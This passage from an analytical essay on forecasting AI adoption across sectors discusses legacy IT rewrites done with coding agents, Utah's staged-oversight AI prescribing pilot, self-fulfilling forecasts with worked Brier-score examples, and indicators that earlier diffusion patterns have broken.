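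Sarma and colleagues doubt that current data can settle the dispute. Rapid uptake suggests low barriers, while the lack of large economic effects could mean either slow integration or the early years of a major change. They think it may be necessary to see how far more capable systems cope with the barriers. In the meantime, a tester can check individual factors, because the two views imply different things about them:

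| Factor | If AI spreads like earlier technologies | If AI does much of the work of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Digital maturity | Sectors with old IT systems stay behind | They catch up as agents replace or work around those systems |
| AI skills | A shortage of specialists slows adoption | Agents do much of the specialists' work |
| Cultural resistance | Cautious sectors adopt late | New firms take customers from cautious ones |
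| Regulation | Slows adoption | Still slows adoption, and explains more of the remaining differences |

### Old IT systems as a changing factor

Hodak and colleagues count old IT systems among the reasons AI will spread slowly in retail banking. Rewriting a large program used to take a team years, but in 2026 engineers using AI agents did it much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code.

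*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team one to two years. By that estimate, the project was about three to seven times faster. The AI bill was about $120,000, or at most 15 cents per line.

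The change was also sudden. Willison (2026) quotes a programmer saying in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since." If a forecaster had estimated the weight of old IT systems from data up to 2025, that estimate could have been outdated within months.

Two successes are not enough to estimate a new weight. People are more likely to write about rewrites that worked, and nobody seems to have counted the failures. In both projects, the makers of a programming tool were also rewriting their own software. A bank replacing its core system has to move millions of accounts while payments continue. It must reproduce rules that may exist only in the old code, keep its connections to other banks working, and satisfy its auditors and regulators.

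How much faster coding helps depends on how much of the project is coding. If coding takes a share s of the total time and becomes f times faster, then:

new time / old time = (1 − s) + s / f

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If agents made coding eight times faster, replacing a bank's core system, assuming it would otherwise take five years, would take 4.6 years if coding is 9% of the work and 2.3 years if it is 61%. Even if coding took no time, the project would take about two years in the second case. These times would fall further if agents also sped up testing and data transfer. The two rewrites don't show whether agents can do that for live banking systems.

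Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas companies had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. If an AI agent could operate a bank's old software as an employee does, the bank might not need to replace it, and the software's age would matter less.

A forecaster can make this factor more durable by scoring the obstacle directly. "Age of the main IT system" stands in for the time and cost of connecting AI to it. If agents halve that time, the system's age stays the same, so its weight has to change. If the forecaster instead scores the expected months of integration work, the score changes and the weight may still be right, but they would have to update such scores often.

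### A regulator that sets the pace

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample.

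At ten new patients a day, the company would reach the last stage after 50 days. A more capable AI would not reach it sooner unless it attracted more patients, and it still could not prescribe anything outside the list. Capability affects whether the state grants approval, but the state's rules determine how quickly the state reduces oversight.

How much regulation matters also depends on how adoption is measured. Doctors can ask a chatbot for advice without waiting for a state program, so a survey of any AI use in health care may show little effect of regulation. A survey of how many prescriptions AI issues on its own would show a very large effect. A framework could therefore do well on the first measure and fail on the second in the same sector.

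Utah's pilot also makes it less clear that AI-specific regulation deserves the minus sign Hodak and colleagues give it, because the pilot's special rules both restrict the AI and allow it to prescribe. A tester could compare Utah with states that have no such program, but would need to account for companies choosing to start where regulators are friendliest.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

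A published forecast can change what investors, companies and legislators do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their rivals to do the same. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

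Expectations about AI are already affecting jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts related to AI they had introduced. A forecast that AI will reduce employment could therefore come true, at least for a while, before AI does the work.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. If a ministry predicts that AI will soon make most loan decisions, legislators may require a person to approve each one. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, since they want laws and norms to keep people in control. If legislators follow their advice and adoption is slow, the result will not show how fast AI would have spread without those laws.

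The forecaster should state a probability for the outcome, including the effects of any likely reaction, and separate probabilities for the main reactions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a restrictive law passes. The chance that a sector crosses its adoption threshold by 2032 is 20% with the law and 60% without it. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 48%. If the law passes and the sector does not cross, the squared errors are:

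| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law passes | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| The sector crosses | 48% | No | 0.23 |
| The sector crosses if the law passes | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The sector crosses if it doesn't pass | 60% | Unresolved | – |

Most of the error came from the forecast about the law. The overall forecast still counts, even if the forecaster's own warning persuaded the legislators. Otherwise forecasters could blame a miss on the law, as with the subsidy law for health records.

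Ordinary scoring rules are designed for forecasters who can't influence the result. A forecaster who gives an event an honest 50% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 95% and lobbies until the event is 95% likely, the expected score improves to 0.05. Testers should therefore score forecasts by AI companies, large investors and governments separately from those by outsiders, and record any financial stake or policy influence each forecaster has in the sector.

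Keeping some forecasts secret would help measure how much publishing a forecast influences adoption. A ministry could forecast adoption in 20 sectors, publish the forecasts for ten chosen at random, and seal the rest until scoring. If the published forecasts came true more often, publication may have contributed. With only 20 sectors, the test could detect only a large effect, and sealed forecasts can't help anyone plan.

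### Early signs that the old relation has broken

Fast growth alone does not show that AI spreads differently, because the fastest of the innovations Mansfield studied reached half of firms in 0.9 years. Stronger evidence would be rapid adoption in the sectors where it is least likely under the framework, by a demanding measure such as AI use in more than three business functions.

| What to watch | Result that would suggest a break |
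|---|---|
| A sector the framework ranks near the bottom | It goes from 10% to 50% adoption within two years |
| The order of all sectors | Rankings two years apart have a correlation below 0.65, the figure for computers over the ten years from 1961 |
| Sectors with old IT systems | They adopt as fast as otherwise similar sectors with modern ones |
| New firms | They account for most of the rise in a slow sector's adoption |
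| Code and releases | Software releases grow almost as fast as the amount of code |

The first result would require a growth rate k of about 1.1, more than twice the national rate since late 2025. The second requires averaging several surveys. For both, the tester should first check that the survey question has not changed.

New firms need separate attention because they can raise a sector's adoption rate even if no existing firm changes. Suppose 20 of a sector's 100 firms use AI. If ten non-users close and ten new firms that use AI replace them, adoption rises from 20% to 30%. A survey that records each firm's age would show that the rise came from new firms. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that Amodei still expected a one-person billion-dollar company in 2026. One such company would be weak evidence, since its valuation might reflect investors' hopes. The market share of young firms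 in banking or health care would be a better measure.

Some signs of transformative AI would appear in AI development before they appeared in any sector survey. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. The rewrite of Bun came close to the first condition, but an engineer supervised it. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter describes plans for an early warning system to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They consider such capabilities necessary for a transformation but not always sufficient. They concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

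There may be little warning before a relation that held in the past breaks down. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that adoption can be swift, and feel sudden, once a technology reaches a certain quality. If so, slow adoption before that point would not indicate whether the old relation was about to break down.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster can allow for this by giving each view a probability, which works better than widening the range around a single date. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the old relation no longer holds. A slow sector has a 90% chance of crossing its threshold by 2032 if the relation no longer holds, and a 20% chance if it still does. The overall chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2, or about 38%.

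Now suppose one of the early signs appears, and the forecaster had judged it 60% likely if the relation has broken and 10% likely if it hasn't. The chance of a break rises to:

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 67%

The chance that the sector crosses by 2032 also rises to 67%. All these probabilities are judgments, so the forecaster should publish them before looking for the signs. When a sign appears, the forecaster can issue a new version of the framework with new weights. The new version starts without a track record, and the tester keeps scoring the old one.
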